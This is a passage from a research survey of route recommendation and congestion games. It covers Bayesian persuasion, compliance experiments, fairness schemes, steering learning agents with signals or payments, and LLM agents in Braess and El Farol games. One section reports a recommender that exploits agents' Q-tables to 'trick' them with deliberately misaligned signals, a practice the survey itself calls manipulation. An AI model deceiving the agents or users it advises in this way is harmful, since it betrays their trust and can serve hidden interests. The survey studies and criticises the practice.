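| No information | 50% | 50% | 1 hour |
| Full public information | 100% | 0% | 1 hour |
| Best advice that drivers obey | 65% | 15% | 0.896 hours |
| Optimum | 50% | 0% | 0.875 hours |

Without information, drivers expect the bridge to take x + 1/2 hours, so half of them use it and both roads take an hour on average. If a radio station announces whether the day is good or bad, everyone takes the bridge on good days and nobody takes it on bad days. With everyone on it, the bridge takes an hour, so the announcement saves no time.

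Now let the recommender privately send a share g of the drivers over the bridge on good days and a share b on bad days, picking them at random. Weighting each travel time by the share of drivers who hear the recommendation gives two obedience conditions:

- For drivers sent over the bridge, g · g + b(b + 1) ≤ g + b, which simplifies to g² + b² ≤ g.
- For drivers sent round the ring road, (1 − g) + (1 − b) ≤ (1 − g)g + (1 − b)(1 + b), which simplifies to (1 − g)² ≤ b(1 − b).

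The average trip takes g² + 1 − g hours on good days and b² + 1 on bad days, so the overall average is

1 − (g − g² − b²)/2

This is lowest at g = 1/2 and b = 0, the optimum, but drivers would not obey that advice. A driver sent round the ring road would infer a two-thirds chance of a bad day. The bridge would take an hour on a bad day and half an hour on a good one, or 50 minutes on average, so the driver would take the bridge.

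Therefore, only the second condition limits the recommender. At the limit, (1 − g)² equals b(1 − b), and the term in brackets reduces to (1 − g) − b, or √(b(1 − b)) − b. Setting its derivative to zero gives 8b² − 8b + 1 = 0, so b ≈ 0.146 and g ≈ 0.646. These values easily satisfy the first condition. The average trip then takes about 0.896 hours, so advice alone closes 83% of the gap between equilibrium and optimum.

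Sending 15% of drivers over the bridge on bad days, when it is the slower road, makes the rest of the advice believable. If nobody used the bridge on bad days, it would take exactly an hour, and a driver sent round the ring road could try the bridge without risking a longer trip. With 15% of drivers on it, the bridge takes 1.146 hours on bad days, just long enough to deter that driver. The drivers sent over the bridge accept the risk because, when they are told to take it, there is an 82% chance of a good day.

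All of this depends on the recommender knowing something that drivers don't. If a rival app reports accidents, drivers know the travel times each morning. The result of Koessler and colleagues then applies to each kind of day separately, and the average returns to an hour. Drivers could cause the same problem by comparing their recommendations, since the share of drivers sent over the bridge reveals the kind of day.

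Economists call this approach information design, or Bayesian persuasion. It influences people's decisions by choosing what they learn. Das, Kamenica and Mirka applied it to traffic in *Reducing Congestion Through Information Design* (2017) and showed that giving drivers only part of the information can reduce congestion. In work first presented the same year, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis found that full disclosure can make congestion worse, while coordinated private recommendations can reduce it. They also considered drivers whose observations on an earlier trip limit what a recommender can keep from them.

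*Information design in Bayesian routing games* (Cianfanelli, Ambrogio and Como, 2023) shows that, for two parallel roads, greater uncertainty makes it easier to give advice that drivers will follow. Suppose a bad day in the example adds 75 minutes to the bridge instead of 60. If the recommender uses the optimal split, a driver sent round the ring road expects the bridge to take an hour on average and has no reason to disobey, so the advice achieves the full optimum.

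In *On Optimality of Private Information in Bayesian Routing Games*, Ambrogio, Cianfanelli and Como (2025) extend the analysis to larger networks whose travel times rise linearly with load. They give exact conditions under which advice can achieve the optimum, provided that the loads on the roads determine how many drivers take each route. These conditions are hard to interpret, and the simpler substitutes they offer become more restrictive as the networks become more general. They also prove that no other kind of message would achieve more than route recommendations that drivers will obey.

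### An experiment with people

The theory assumes that drivers know the recommender's rule and can work out what each recommendation implies. Most laboratory tests of correlated equilibrium have used two players with two options each. *An Experimental Study on Learning Correlated Equilibrium in Routing Games* (Zhu and Savla, 2022) reports that people in those tests followed recommendations more often when they understood the rule, they trusted the other player to obey, and both players could do better than at an ordinary equilibrium.

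Zhu and Savla tested route advice on 33 undergraduates at the University of Southern California. Each participant sat alone at a computer and chose one of three routes in each of 100 rounds, with simulated drivers making up the rest of the traffic. Traffic was in one of five states, which the participant could not see. The screen showed the forecast travel times in every state, a recommended route, and a rating out of 5 for how good the recommendations had been. After choosing, the participant saw the actual travel times and rated the recommendation. The advice came from an obedient rule that would cut total travel time by about 13% from the equilibrium without advice.

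Participants followed about 87% of all recommendations. The displayed rating started at 2.5 in every session and reached about 4.67 by the end of the last one. Participants followed recommendations more often when the rating was higher, and the rating explained 95% of the variation in how often they did so.

This is weak evidence that people follow recommendations because doing so saves them time. The experimenters had told participants to follow recommendations in proportion to the rating. They also paid participants a $10 fee plus a bonus of up to $10 for choosing routes as earlier participants had, with no bonus for short trips. The ratings are also doubtful, because the slider started at 5 and 24 of the 33 participants submitted a 5 in at least half of their rounds.

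Zhu and Savla used the experiment to test their earlier model, in which drivers disobey in proportion to their average regret and everyone eventually complies with obedient advice. They measured regret as how much longer the recommended route took than the fastest one. If regret drives compliance, ratings should fall as regret rises, but they found no good fit between the two across all 3,300 rounds. A moderate relationship appeared only after they excluded low ratings and low levels of regret, which removed more than half of the data. Most participants seem to have used a simpler method, with 21 reporting that they followed the advice whenever the rating was above some threshold, on average about 4.2.

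### Learning from how drivers respond

A real recommender wouldn't know drivers' costs in advance. Three studies from 2025 try to infer what it needs to know from drivers' responses, but each infers something different.

In *Actively Learning to Coordinate in Convex Games via Approximate Correlated Equilibrium* (Fang, Deshwal and Yu, 2025), the coordinator proposes a random mixture of traffic plans, and each player reports their regret, which is how much they could save by ignoring the proposal. A statistical model then predicts the average regret for mixtures the coordinator hasn't tried, and the coordinator proposes the one with the largest predicted improvement.

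Tests of the method used Sioux Falls, a standard benchmark network with 24 junctions and 76 links. Two or four players each routed a whole stream of traffic between two points, so they resembled delivery companies more than individual drivers. Regret fell within relatively few rounds of questions. With four players, final regret was about ten times lower when the coordinator mixed plans chosen to be as different as possible than when it mixed random ones.

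Low regret in this test doesn't quite establish obedience. Fang and colleagues compare following the advice with one fixed alternative, which tests only for a coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker condition than obedience. They offer a proof that the difference doesn't matter in their class of games, but one step lets the alternative depend on what the other players do. Koessler and colleagues cite a game with a convex potential in which the two conditions give different results. The method also minimises regret rather than travel time, so it could produce advice that players accept but that leaves the roads congested. A player who exaggerates their regret might also get a better route.

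Bang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Route Recommendations for Traffic Management Under Learned Partial Driver Compliance*, accept that some drivers will disobey and plan around them. They trained a model on 200 simulated days to predict whether a driver would follow a given recommendation, and it was right about 86% of the time. The recommender then chose routes so that the expected traffic, including disobedient drivers, came as close as possible to the optimum. On a grid of 16 junctions, the total travel times were:

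| Scenario | Travel time compared with perfect compliance |
|---|---|
| Recommender knows each driver's chance of complying | +2.4% |
| Recommender has learned to predict compliance | +2.5% |
| Recommender wrongly assumes that everyone complies | +2.7% |
| Drivers choose selfishly, without recommendations | +77% |

Predicting compliance reduced travel time by only 0.2%, although Bang and colleagues expect a larger benefit on more complex networks. Nearly all the improvement came from simply giving drivers recommendations, which was likely because the simulation included a penalty for leaving the recommended route. The result with selfish routing is also far worse than the 30% that Youn and colleagues computed for the worst case in Boston, so these drivers may not have been at an equilibrium.

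A driver's willingness to comply can also change with experience. *Iterative Recommendations based on Monte Carlo Sampling and Trust Estimation* (Brown, Nadendla and Das, 2025) represents trust as a number between 0 and 1. A driver with trust 0.25 weights the recommender's estimate of a route's travel time at 25% and their own at 75%. The recommender can suggest up to three routes, one at a time, and updates its estimate of the driver's trust after each response. In simulations on Sioux Falls, the error in the trust estimate sometimes grew at first but approached zero after about forty interactions.

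Better estimates of trust did little to reduce congestion. In a two-road test based on Manhattan, Brown and colleagues advised only one driver, so even a driver who always obeyed reduced congestion by only about 0.01% compared with one who chose selfishly. The obedient driver's own trips, however, were 14–19% shorter, because the recommender knew more about the traffic. The test therefore shows how a recommender might win over a driver who doubts good advice, but it offers little evidence about drivers who have good reason to doubt that the advice is in their interest.

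### Who gets the slower road

In the bridge example, 35% of drivers spend an hour on the ring road on good days while the others cross the bridge in 39 minutes. On bad days, 15% spend 69 minutes on the bridge although the ring road takes an hour. Each recommendation is reasonable given what the driver knows, but if these drivers later look up the travel times, they will find that the recommender knowingly sent them on the slower route. This could affect compliance as well as fairness. Zhu and Savla cite a 2018 experiment in which unequal payoffs made recommendations less effective.

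One reply is to have drivers take turns. Ambrogio and colleagues call advice fair if, on any given day, all drivers making the same trip have the same chance of getting each recommendation. The recommender can arrange the drivers in an imaginary circle, pick a random starting point each day and send the first 65% from that point over the bridge. This produces exactly the right load, and over many days everyone averages about 54 minutes instead of 60. Requiring fairness does not worsen the result here, because a driver's reasons for obeying depend on how many others get each recommendation, not on who they are.

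Taking turns doesn't make drivers follow advice they would otherwise reject. If the ten drivers in the bridge game alternated between the roads in groups of five, each would average 7.5 minutes instead of 10, but a driver who took the bridge every day would average 5.5. Even in the good-day example, a driver who always takes the bridge averages 0.896 hours, the same as one who obeys. A recommender could give drivers a reason to follow a ring-road recommendation by sending 67% of them over the bridge on good days instead of 65%. Those who ignored the recommendation would then lose about 1.6%, and the average trip would lengthen only slightly, to 0.901 hours.

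Equal chances are also a limited kind of fairness. They apply only to drivers with the same start and destination, so people from one neighbourhood could still get the slower roads more often than people from another. They also do not help a driver who is sent the slow way on a morning when being late matters.

The recommender could instead limit how much slower any recommended route may be. On good days, drivers on the ring road currently take 55% longer than those on the bridge. With a limit of 25%, the recommender would have to send 80% of drivers over the bridge on good days. Sending about 4% over it on bad days would be enough to keep the advice credible. The average trip would take 0.921 hours, which would still close 63% of the gap to the optimum, so a fairly strict limit gives up only about a quarter of the benefit.

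Compensation can achieve more, because it changes what drivers want to do. In the ten-driver game with five drivers on each road, suppose each bridge driver pays an amount worth 2.25 minutes into a pool, which the five ring-road drivers share equally. Counting the payments as time, a bridge trip is equivalent to 7.25 minutes and a ring-road trip to 7.75. Nobody gains by switching, and everyone is better off than at the equilibrium where all ten take the bridge. But this scheme combines a toll with a subsidy, so a recommender can offer it only if it can handle money.

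*A Cooperative Compliance Control Framework for Socially Optimal Mixed Traffic Routing* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a refundable toll. Drivers deposit tokens in a digital wallet before setting off. They get them all back if they follow the recommended route, and lose some at each junction where they leave it. In a simulation of 1,000 trips on part of Boston's road network, the average trip time fell by 23%, from 1,343 seconds to 1,029, and the longest fell from 2,130 seconds to 1,340. The probability of compliance rose to about 0.9 after five junctions.

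The toll would probably achieve less than these gains suggest. Drivers in the comparison chose routes as if the roads were empty, so some of the improvement comes from better information about traffic. The rise in compliance follows from a formula in which losing tokens makes drivers more likely to obey, and Li and colleagues did not test that formula on people.

Penalties also raise fairness problems. Li and colleagues note that congestion charges tend to favour wealthier drivers, and they describe an alternative in which everyone gets "karma" credits that they can spend on fast lanes but not sell. In their own scheme, when some drivers refuse to comply whatever the penalty, the rest must comply more often. If a tenth of drivers always refuse, the others must comply 89% of the time to keep average compliance at 80%. This puts the extra burden on the drivers who were already cooperating,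 although Li and colleagues present it as a way of addressing unfairness.

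## Steering agents while they learn

Drivers who know how long each route takes would ignore advice to stay off the added link in the Braess network. Q-learners have only estimates from their own past trips, and a recommender can influence which trips they take. In 2025 Carissimo and colleagues used this influence to bring Q-learners close to the optimum by sending signals, without tolls or altered rewards.

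### A recommendation as a row in a table

The agents treat the recommendation as their state, so each agent keeps a separate row of estimates for every possible signal. The signals could just as well be colours as route names. An agent has no built-in tendency to obey and learns from experience what to do when it sees red.

Suppose one of 100 agents on the Braess network has the table below. The entries are estimated trip times in minutes, so the agent picks the lowest number in the row.

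| Signal | Through A | Through B | Cross | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 102 | 105 | 96 | Cross |
| Blue | 93 | 108 | 99 | Through A |

One round then goes as follows:

1. The recommender reads every agent's table. It finds that this agent will cross on red and go through A on blue.
2. The route through A is short of drivers, so the recommender sends blue.
3. The agent goes through A. If 40 agents take each outer route and 20 cross, its trip lasts 96 minutes.
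4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the agent raises its blue estimate for that route from 93 to 93.3 minutes. Every other entry stays the same.

The agent could have crossed in about 73 minutes, but its estimate for crossing in the blue row is still 99 minutes. Only random exploratory trips could correct that estimate, and after two or three of them the agent would start crossing on blue as well.

Red would have been a poor choice that day, because a quick crossing makes the link look even better. But when 80 agents cross, the crossing takes 108 minutes. Seven such trips on red would push the agent's red estimate for crossing above 102, and it would then go through A on either signal. Carissimo and colleagues describe this as "tricking" the agents into thinking the link is slower than it is.

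### What the recommender aims for

The recommender's formal goal is to bring the agents' choices as close as possible to the optimal distribution. Its score in each round is the negative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

D = sum of P(a) · log(P(a) / P*(a)), over every route a

P(a) is the probability that an agent takes route a, and P*(a) is the share of agents on that route at the optimum. The recommender tries to maximise its total score over time, with later rounds counting for less.

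On the Braess network, this formula can't distinguish one crossing agent from a hundred. No agent uses the crossing link at the optimum, so P* is zero for that link, and D is infinite whenever the probability of crossing is above zero.

The flaw doesn't affect the experiment, because the recommender there followed a rule of thumb instead of optimising the score directly. With 100 agents and three signals, there are 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, ways to hand out the signals each round. The recommender first works out which routes each agent would take under at least one of the signals. It then fills the outer routes towards their targets, choosing the signals that most improve the agents' estimates for those routes. Agents who would cross whatever signal they saw get the one that most worsens their estimate for crossing.

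### Why more signals help, and constant ones don't

A route is reachable for an agent if at least one row of its table ranks that route first. Carissimo and colleagues prove two theorems about reachability:

- Adding a signal never makes a reachable route unreachable, since the old rows remain.
- If every route has some chance of coming first in each new row, the chance that a given route is still unreachable shrinks to zero as the number of signals grows.

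For example, if each route comes first with probability 1/3, a given route is missing from a three-row table 30% of the time. With 93 rows, this almost never happens.

Both theorems apply to an agent's table at one moment. They don't show that a route stays reachable after the agent uses a row and updates it, and on the Braess network the updates tend to favour crossing. The theorems therefore explain why extra signals give the recommender more options, but they don't guarantee that it can keep the agents at the optimum.

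A signal that never changes has no effect. An agent that sees red every morning uses and updates only its red row, as if it had a single row and no recommender. This holds even if half the agents always see "A" and the other half always see "B".

A simpler test of a well-timed change removes the link and leaves only the two outer routes. An even split between them is both the equilibrium and the optimum. All 100 agents start with an estimate of 90 minutes for both routes under both signals, and they break ties by going through A. Without useful signals, they all go through A, find that it takes 120 minutes, all switch to B, and keep alternating between the two routes.

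The recommender can stop this in two rounds. It first sends everyone the signal "B". They all go through A anyway and have a slow trip, so each agent now prefers B on seeing "B" but still goes through A on seeing "A". In the second round, the recommender sends "A" to half the agents and "B" to the rest. Every trip then takes 90 minutes, and the recommender can leave the signals unchanged. Nobody is worse off for following them, because the recommender has only helped the agents settle into an equilibrium.

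### The experiment on the Braess network

With the link open, the recommender must keep agents away from the equilibrium. Carissimo and colleagues varied the number of agents from 100 to 900 and the number of signals from 3 to 93. They ran each setting 40 times, and the agents learned for 10,000 rounds while their exploration rate fell to zero. The comparison groups received either random signals or none.

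Optimised signals gave the shortest trips at every population size. With 93 optimised signals, the agents' trip times ended very close to the optimum of 90 minutes. With three, trips were about as short as those of agents without signals, which were already below the equilibrium of 120 minutes, and the agents reached that level only slightly sooner. Random signals gave the longest trips throughout, and with three of them the agents converged to the equilibrium.

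The gain must come from how the recommender chose its signals, because random signals slow learning just as much and did worse than no signals. The random signals control for slower learning, which alone could have kept the agents from discovering how fast the link was. With 93 signals, an agent uses each row about 108 times in 10,000 rounds instead of about 3,333 times. Slower learning may still help the recommender, since each row gets fewer exploratory trips that could correct it.

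### How much depends on the assumptions

The recommender knows every entry in every agent's table, an assumption that Carissimo and colleagues call "God-like". They defend it by arguing that real recommenders also model their users, often by sorting them into groups. Group averages wouldn't be enough here, though, because two agents of the same type can respond to blue in opposite ways.

The assumption could hold for software agents. A routing service knows which signals it sent, which routes the agents took and how long the trips lasted. If it also knew the agents' learning rule and starting estimates, it could reconstruct their tables exactly. It couldn't do this for people, and Carissimo and colleagues say their model doesn't apply directly to humans.

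The agents' simplicity matters more. They learn about each signal separately, so what they learn about the link on a red day doesn't affect what they do on a blue one. An agent that pooled its experience would have one estimate per route, and the signals would no longer influence it. Its owner would have good reason to make that change, because with 100 agents at the optimum, one that ignored the signals and crossed would take 61 minutes instead of 90. The advice therefore fails the obedience condition by a wide margin, and the agents follow it only because they haven't learned that crossing is faster.

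Carissimo and colleagues suspect that signals can't steer no-regret learners at all. The regret calculation in the section on learning agents proves this for the Braess network, because it holds whatever signals the agents receive.

### Noise and alignment

In an appendix, the recommender knows less and assumes that agents always take the route they rank first, so it mispredicts some of those who explore. This is a mild test because the recommender still knows the tables, which hold what every agent has learned. Random choices alone also shorten trips on this network, so the results should be compared with those of other agents at the same exploration rate.

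In this test the signals were the names of the three routes. Carissimo and colleagues call a signal aligned if the named route is the one the agent ranks first on seeing it. They treat alignment as a measure of trust, and call it manipulative to send a signal knowing that it is misaligned. They then compared the original recommender with one that sent aligned signals whenever it could, using 100 agents with two kinds of starting table:

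| Starting tables | Original recommender | Recommender that prefers aligned signals |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Shortest trips, poor alignment | Long trips, highest alignment |
| Misaligned | Nearly the same trip times as above | Shortest trips once exploration exceeds 8%, and better alignment |

Carissimo and colleagues conclude that shortening trips can reduce alignment. The first row supports this, but in the second row the more honest recommender produces both shorter trips and better alignment when agents explore enough.

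Alignment is also a weak measure of the recommender's honesty. An agent that is told "A", ranks A first and takes A counts as aligned even if crossing would have been half an hour faster. A recommender that misled every agent thoroughly enough could therefore get a perfect score.

### The manipulation objection

A recommender could use the same method for other goals, such as keeping 99 agents on the outer routes and leaving the link to a favoured customer, who would cross in about an hour. Carissimo and colleagues call the task a "Learning Dynamic Manipulation Problem", note that the recommender need not aim for shorter trips, and say their formalism "should be as alarming as it may be insightful". They also suggest that extra signals may work by confusing the agents, and compare this to digital systems that bombard people with information.

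Q-learners are vulnerable to other agents as well as to recommenders. *Strategizing against Q-learners* (Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin, 2024) studies opponents who know that a player uses Q-learning. These opponents treat the player's estimates as a system to control, much as the recommender does, and use them for their own gain.

One defence of the recommender is that it cuts every agent's trip from 120 minutes to about 90. This would be a strong argument if the owners knew about the scheme and had agreed to it. But owners who had agreed could program their agents to avoid the link, so nobody would need to mislead the agents.

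### Steering with payments

A mediator that can pay agents can steer them without deception, including agents that are much harder to fool. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) assumes only that the agents are no-regret learners and that the mediator knows the game.

Their method works on Ana and Ben, the two drivers who can get stuck on 15-minute trips over each other's bridges because a driver who switched back alone would have a 20-minute trip. Suppose a mediator promises each driver a payment worth 6 minutes for using their nearer bridge on any day the other driver doesn't use theirs. Switching back alone now counts as 14 minutes, so each driver's nearer bridge is better whatever the other driver does. Once both have learned to use their nearer bridges, the mediator pays nothing.

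The general method adds a small bonus for choosing the target action, in case an agent would otherwise be indifferent. A larger bonus gets agents to the target sooner but costs more. With typical learners and the best bonus size, the average payment and the gap from the target both shrink in proportion to T^(−1/4) over T rounds, so halving them takes 16 times as many rounds. The average payment approaches zero, but Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed total budget is enough, because learners could return to the bad equilibrium once the money ran out and still have no regret.

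Payments can fade away like this only if the target is already an equilibrium, and the Braess optimum isn't one. To keep drivers on the outer routes, the mediator would have to pay each of them the equivalent of about half an hour on every trip. A toll on the link worth half an hour would have the same effect and cost nothing, since nobody would use the link, but the mediator in this model can only pay drivers, not charge them.

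Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, allow payments to continue as long as the payer finds them worthwhile. On the Braess network with continuous traffic, moving everyone to the outer routes would save each driver 30 minutes but require payments worth 30 minutes per driver. A planner who weighed travel time and payments equally would do better to send a quarter of the drivers along each outer route and pay each of them the equivalent of 15 minutes. Across all drivers, the average trip would take 97.5 minutes and the average payment would be worth 7.5 minutes, for a total of 105 instead of 120.

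This second method also works when the planner doesn't know what the agents want. The planner repeatedly lowers the payment for whichever action an agent picks and raises the payments for the others. On average, the payments come to offset the agent's preferences exactly, which reveals those preferences. Signals keep the learning about each agent separate, so the planner can study one agent while paying the others not to change their actions.

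### When the learning rule is unknown

No-regret learning is a demanding assumption because it requires agents to take their whole history into account. In *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2024) study agents whose next strategy depends only on their current one and the latest rewards. The mediator knows the game and has a list of possible learning rules, but not which one the agents use. It gets only one attempt and can't reset the agents if that attempt fails.

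One test used a stag hunt in which the agents learned either slowly or fast. A trained steering strategy had 500 steps to bring them to the better equilibrium:

| Steering strategy | Slow learners: success rate and cost | Fast learners: success rate and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Designed for slow learners | 99%, 10.6 | 100%, 8.2 |
| Designed for fast learners | 13%, 7.6 | 100%, 5.6 |
| Estimates the speed while steering | 87%, 10.5 | 99%, 6.1 |

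Strategies that assumed the wrong learning speed either overpaid or usually failed. The adaptive strategy mostly avoided both problems, but it still failed with slow learners about one time in eight.

In a second test, some of the ten agents slowed their learning when payments were high, which let them collect more. The mediator had to pay enough to expose this behaviour before it could plan around it. When it chose payments for that purpose, it identified the agents' types almost perfectly within 30 steps, while random payments took more than 300. The mediator could observe a sample of each agent's learning rate at every step, and a real mediator would probably have less information. Still, the test included agents that change how they learn because someone is steering them, which the recommendation experiment did not.

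*Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (2025) extends payments to very large populations whose rewards are unknown at the start. Learning about the agents requires more than the payments needed to keep them at the target, but the extra amount per round becomes negligible over time.

### Steering with information alone

Later work on steering without payments mostly confirms that honest signals have limited power. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues, 2025) studies two players who decide whether to invest without knowing whether conditions are good or bad. A mediator who does know sends them public signals. For some targets, no signals are enough, even combined with payments whose average shrinks to zero. The mediator then has to keep paying a minimum amount every round. A round of signalling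 before the game starts can speed up learning, but only by a constant factor.

Alanqary, Baba and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games*, drop the assumption that the recommender knows the agents' preferences. Their moderator observes only whether agents follow its recommendations, and gradually learns to give advice they have little reason to ignore. The agents know the rule behind the recommendations, so the moderator can't use the trick that worked on Q-learners. On the Braess network, it would eventually tell nearly everyone to cross.

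The guarantees for this method, and for learning preferences through payments, weaken as the number of joint outcomes grows. Ten drivers choosing between two roads have 1,024 joint outcomes, which is manageable, but a hundred agents choosing among three routes have about 5 × 10^47. Methods designed for congestion games should need far less information, since only the load on each route matters.

A planner can also decide what agents learn about one another. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026), ten copies of a small language model played for 20 rounds. The planner could add links that let some agents see others' past choices, but couldn't pay agents or pass on messages. In a congestion game about a venue that is pleasant only when uncrowded, the group tended to do worse as the planner added more links. The agents reacted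 to the same past choices, so they tended to crowd the venue or avoid it together. With the number of links fixed at 40, the worst arrangement was two tight clusters joined by a bridge.

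## Language models as the players

A language model can play a congestion game without any training on it. The experimenter describes the game, adds a record of earlier rounds and asks the model to choose, usually after written reasoning. A Q-learner carries its estimates from one round to the next, but a language model's only record of earlier rounds is the text in its prompt. Its play therefore depends on how the experimenter describes those rounds and on whether other copies of the model react to the description in the same way.

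### Eight ways to describe the past

Goodyear and colleagues repeated the human Braess experiment, with its 18 drivers and 40 rounds, using copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o as the drivers. They varied the record of past rounds given to each agent in three ways. The record was either the full transcript, including the agent's own earlier reasoning, or a short summary of results. It listed either the points the agent had earned or its regret, meaning how many more points the best route would have earned. It showed either everyone's choices or only the agent's own.

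These are the results with the link open. The last column gives the average cost of a trip if every round had the average loads:

| Record | Feedback | Choices shown | Drivers crossing | Cost at average loads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Points | Everyone's | 4.7 | 298 |
| Transcript | Points | Own | 8.3 | 305 |
| Transcript | Regret | Everyone's | 9.9 | 311 |
| Transcript | Regret | Own | 17.5 | 353 |
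| Summary | Points | Everyone's | 10.9 | 315 |
| Summary | Points | Own | 15.9 | 344 |
| Summary | Regret | Everyone's | 17.4 | 355 |
| Summary | Regret | Own | 17.7 | 358 |
| Human subjects | – | – | 14.8 | 337 |
| Equilibrium | – | – | 18 | 360 |

Summaries, regrets and less information about others each brought more agents onto the link, whatever the other two settings were. With all three, the agents played closer to the equilibrium than people did, and closer than two standard no-regret algorithms, which put about 14 drivers on the link. Goodyear and colleagues treat this as the better result, but the equilibrium on this network is slower for everyone, so the format that helped each agent choose well also gave the group its longest trips. Regret feedback probably works like telling Q-learners about the routes they didn't take, since an agent that sees its regret can easily tell that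 the link is faster.

The averages in the first row are close to optimal, but the number of agents on each outer route varied by nearly seven around its average. If that spread reflects changes from round to round, the average trip cost about 350 points, little better than the equilibrium. On the same assumption, the summary with points and everyone's choices was the best format for the group, with an average trip cost of about 319 points.

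### Splitting between two roads

Without the link, the 18 agents had to split evenly between two routes. Average loads were close to nine and nine in almost every format, but individual rounds varied widely. When agents read full transcripts, the emptier route had only about 15% of the drivers in a typical round. With a split of 15 and 3, drivers lose an average of 340 points each, compared with 300 for an even split. When agents read summaries, the emptier route had about 40%, and a split of 11 and 7 loses them an average of 304. Goodyear and colleagues suggest that agents with full transcripts often reacted only to the latest round. If most agents do that, they all switch routes at once.

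Liu, Yang and Yin (2025), in *LLM-ABM for Transportation*, got a steadier result with 40 agents. One route took 20 minutes plus 3 for each driver on it, and the other took 40 minutes plus 1 for each driver. On the first day all 40 agents chose the route that is faster when empty, and the trip took 140 minutes. After six days, 15 agents were on that route and 25 on the other. Both routes then took 65 minutes, and no agent switched for the rest of the 20 days. This split is the equilibrium, and its average trip is only about half a minute longer than the optimum.

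The agents' instructions made them reluctant to change their habits, so after a bad day some moved and others stayed. Liu and colleagues say that this inertia helps identical agents make different choices. Having each driver switch only with some probability has the same effect. In a companion test, where agents chose when to leave home, removing the inertia slowed or prevented convergence.

Sun and Li (2025) found in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* that traffic stayed unstable when language models made every decision. They replaced the individual agents with one model that represents a whole group of drivers and holds a probability for each route. Each day the model reads the travel times and selects routes to use more. A fixed formula then raises the probabilities of those routes, in steps that shrink over time. Traffic settled near the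 equilibrium on all three networks they tested. The formula probably explains much of this result, since shrinking steps also stabilise much simpler learners.

### The El Farol bar

In the El Farol bar problem, agents independently choose between going to a bar and staying at home, knowing only past attendance. The economist Brian Arthur named it after a bar in Santa Fe that was pleasant on Thursday evenings unless too many people came. The limit is usually set at 60% of the population. As with routing apps, a forecast becomes wrong if everyone acts on it. Most versions count staying at home as the right choice on crowded nights, so both options get worse as more agents choose them, which makes the problem a congestion game with two resources.

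Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, placed 20 copies of GPT-4o on a grid with a bar in the middle. The agents could move around and message others nearby. The bar became uncomfortable once 12 agents were inside, but only those inside could tell, and none knew the limit. In all ten runs, attendance settled slightly above it. Takata and colleagues compare this to people accepting a result that is good enough. The bar would have become comfortable for everyone still inside if a few agents had left, and one agent did leave to make room for others. However, the instructions gave the agents no goal, so staying in a crowded bar with friends was not necessarily a mistake.

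In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) set an explicit goal and told the agents the capacity. With four agents and room for two, larger models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller ones such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku did so in 53.8%. Four agents flipping coins would overload it only 31% of the time. The runs also differed in the personalities described in the prompts and in how the experimenters added randomness, so model size may not explain the difference.

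Personality seems to have mattered more. When groups of three agents, all using larger models, shared one place, cautious agents overloaded it in 25% of rounds, contrarians in 70%, trend-followers in 81% and optimists in 89%.

In Mori and Johnson's data on these groups of three, the optimists overloaded the resource because each of them kept requesting it, with little sign that their choices were correlated. The groups scored between 2.88 and 2.98 on a measure of diversity where 3 means uncorrelated choices. Mori and Johnson argue instead that capable models reason alike and therefore move together, but four independent agents who each went 74% of the time would also match the larger models' 72.5%. The distinction affects the remedy, because agents who request the resource too often need to request it less, rather than become less alike as agents with correlated choices would.

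### Scarcity and sophistication

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, concludes that whether sophistication helps or harms depends on how scarce the resource is. Seven agents competed for between one and six places. Each agent used a very small language model, such as GPT-2, with 124 to 410 million parameters. The model read recent attendance as a string of digits and predicted the next digit. Separate code turned this prediction into a probability that there would be room, and the agent's "disposition" set how strongly it followed or opposed that forecast. The more sophisticated populations combined different models, let dispositions adapt, and let agents with similar dispositions form groups.

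The simplest population had the least overload when there were places for fewer than about half the agents, but the most sophisticated populations had almost none when there were more places. Johnson therefore recommends that a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations give the cars identical cheap software, but that it invest in varied models that learn if it has five stations.

The comparison is uneven, because the simplest population is a calculation in which each agent asks for a place with probability equal to capacity divided by population. The other agents never see the capacity, although the code that interprets their forecasts uses it. Even seven agents who ignored the capacity and flipped fair coins would produce a crossover at the same point:

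| Places for seven agents | Overload if agents match the capacity | Overload if agents flip fair coins |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |

The crossover therefore requires only agents whose demand doesn't adjust to capacity, not intelligence. In the populations that formed groups, three or four agents typically asked for a place, however many places there were. Their overload was low when places were plentiful partly because they left some places empty.

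Johnson also reports that some agents do very well while the system fails. With a single place available, the most successful agents won 84% of rounds, although the resource was overloaded in 91.5% of rounds. An agent that requests a place in an overloaded round loses, so these agents must have won mostly by not requesting one.

### What a better model is worth when others have it

The minority game is a simplified version of the El Farol problem. An odd number of players each choose side A or side B, and those on the less crowded side get +1 while the others get −1. With 11 players, the best possible outcome is a split of five and six, which gives an average of −0.09 per player. Players who choose by flipping a coin average −0.25.

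Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, use this game to study what happens when some players have a stronger model than the rest. In their theory, ordinary players lean slightly towards one side, choosing it with probability 1/2 + ε. Strong players notice the lean and choose the opposite side with probability q. If a share f of the players are strong, the ordinary players tilt the vote by 2ε(1 − f), and the strong players tilt it the other way by (2q − 1)f. The two cancel out at

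f* = 2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1)

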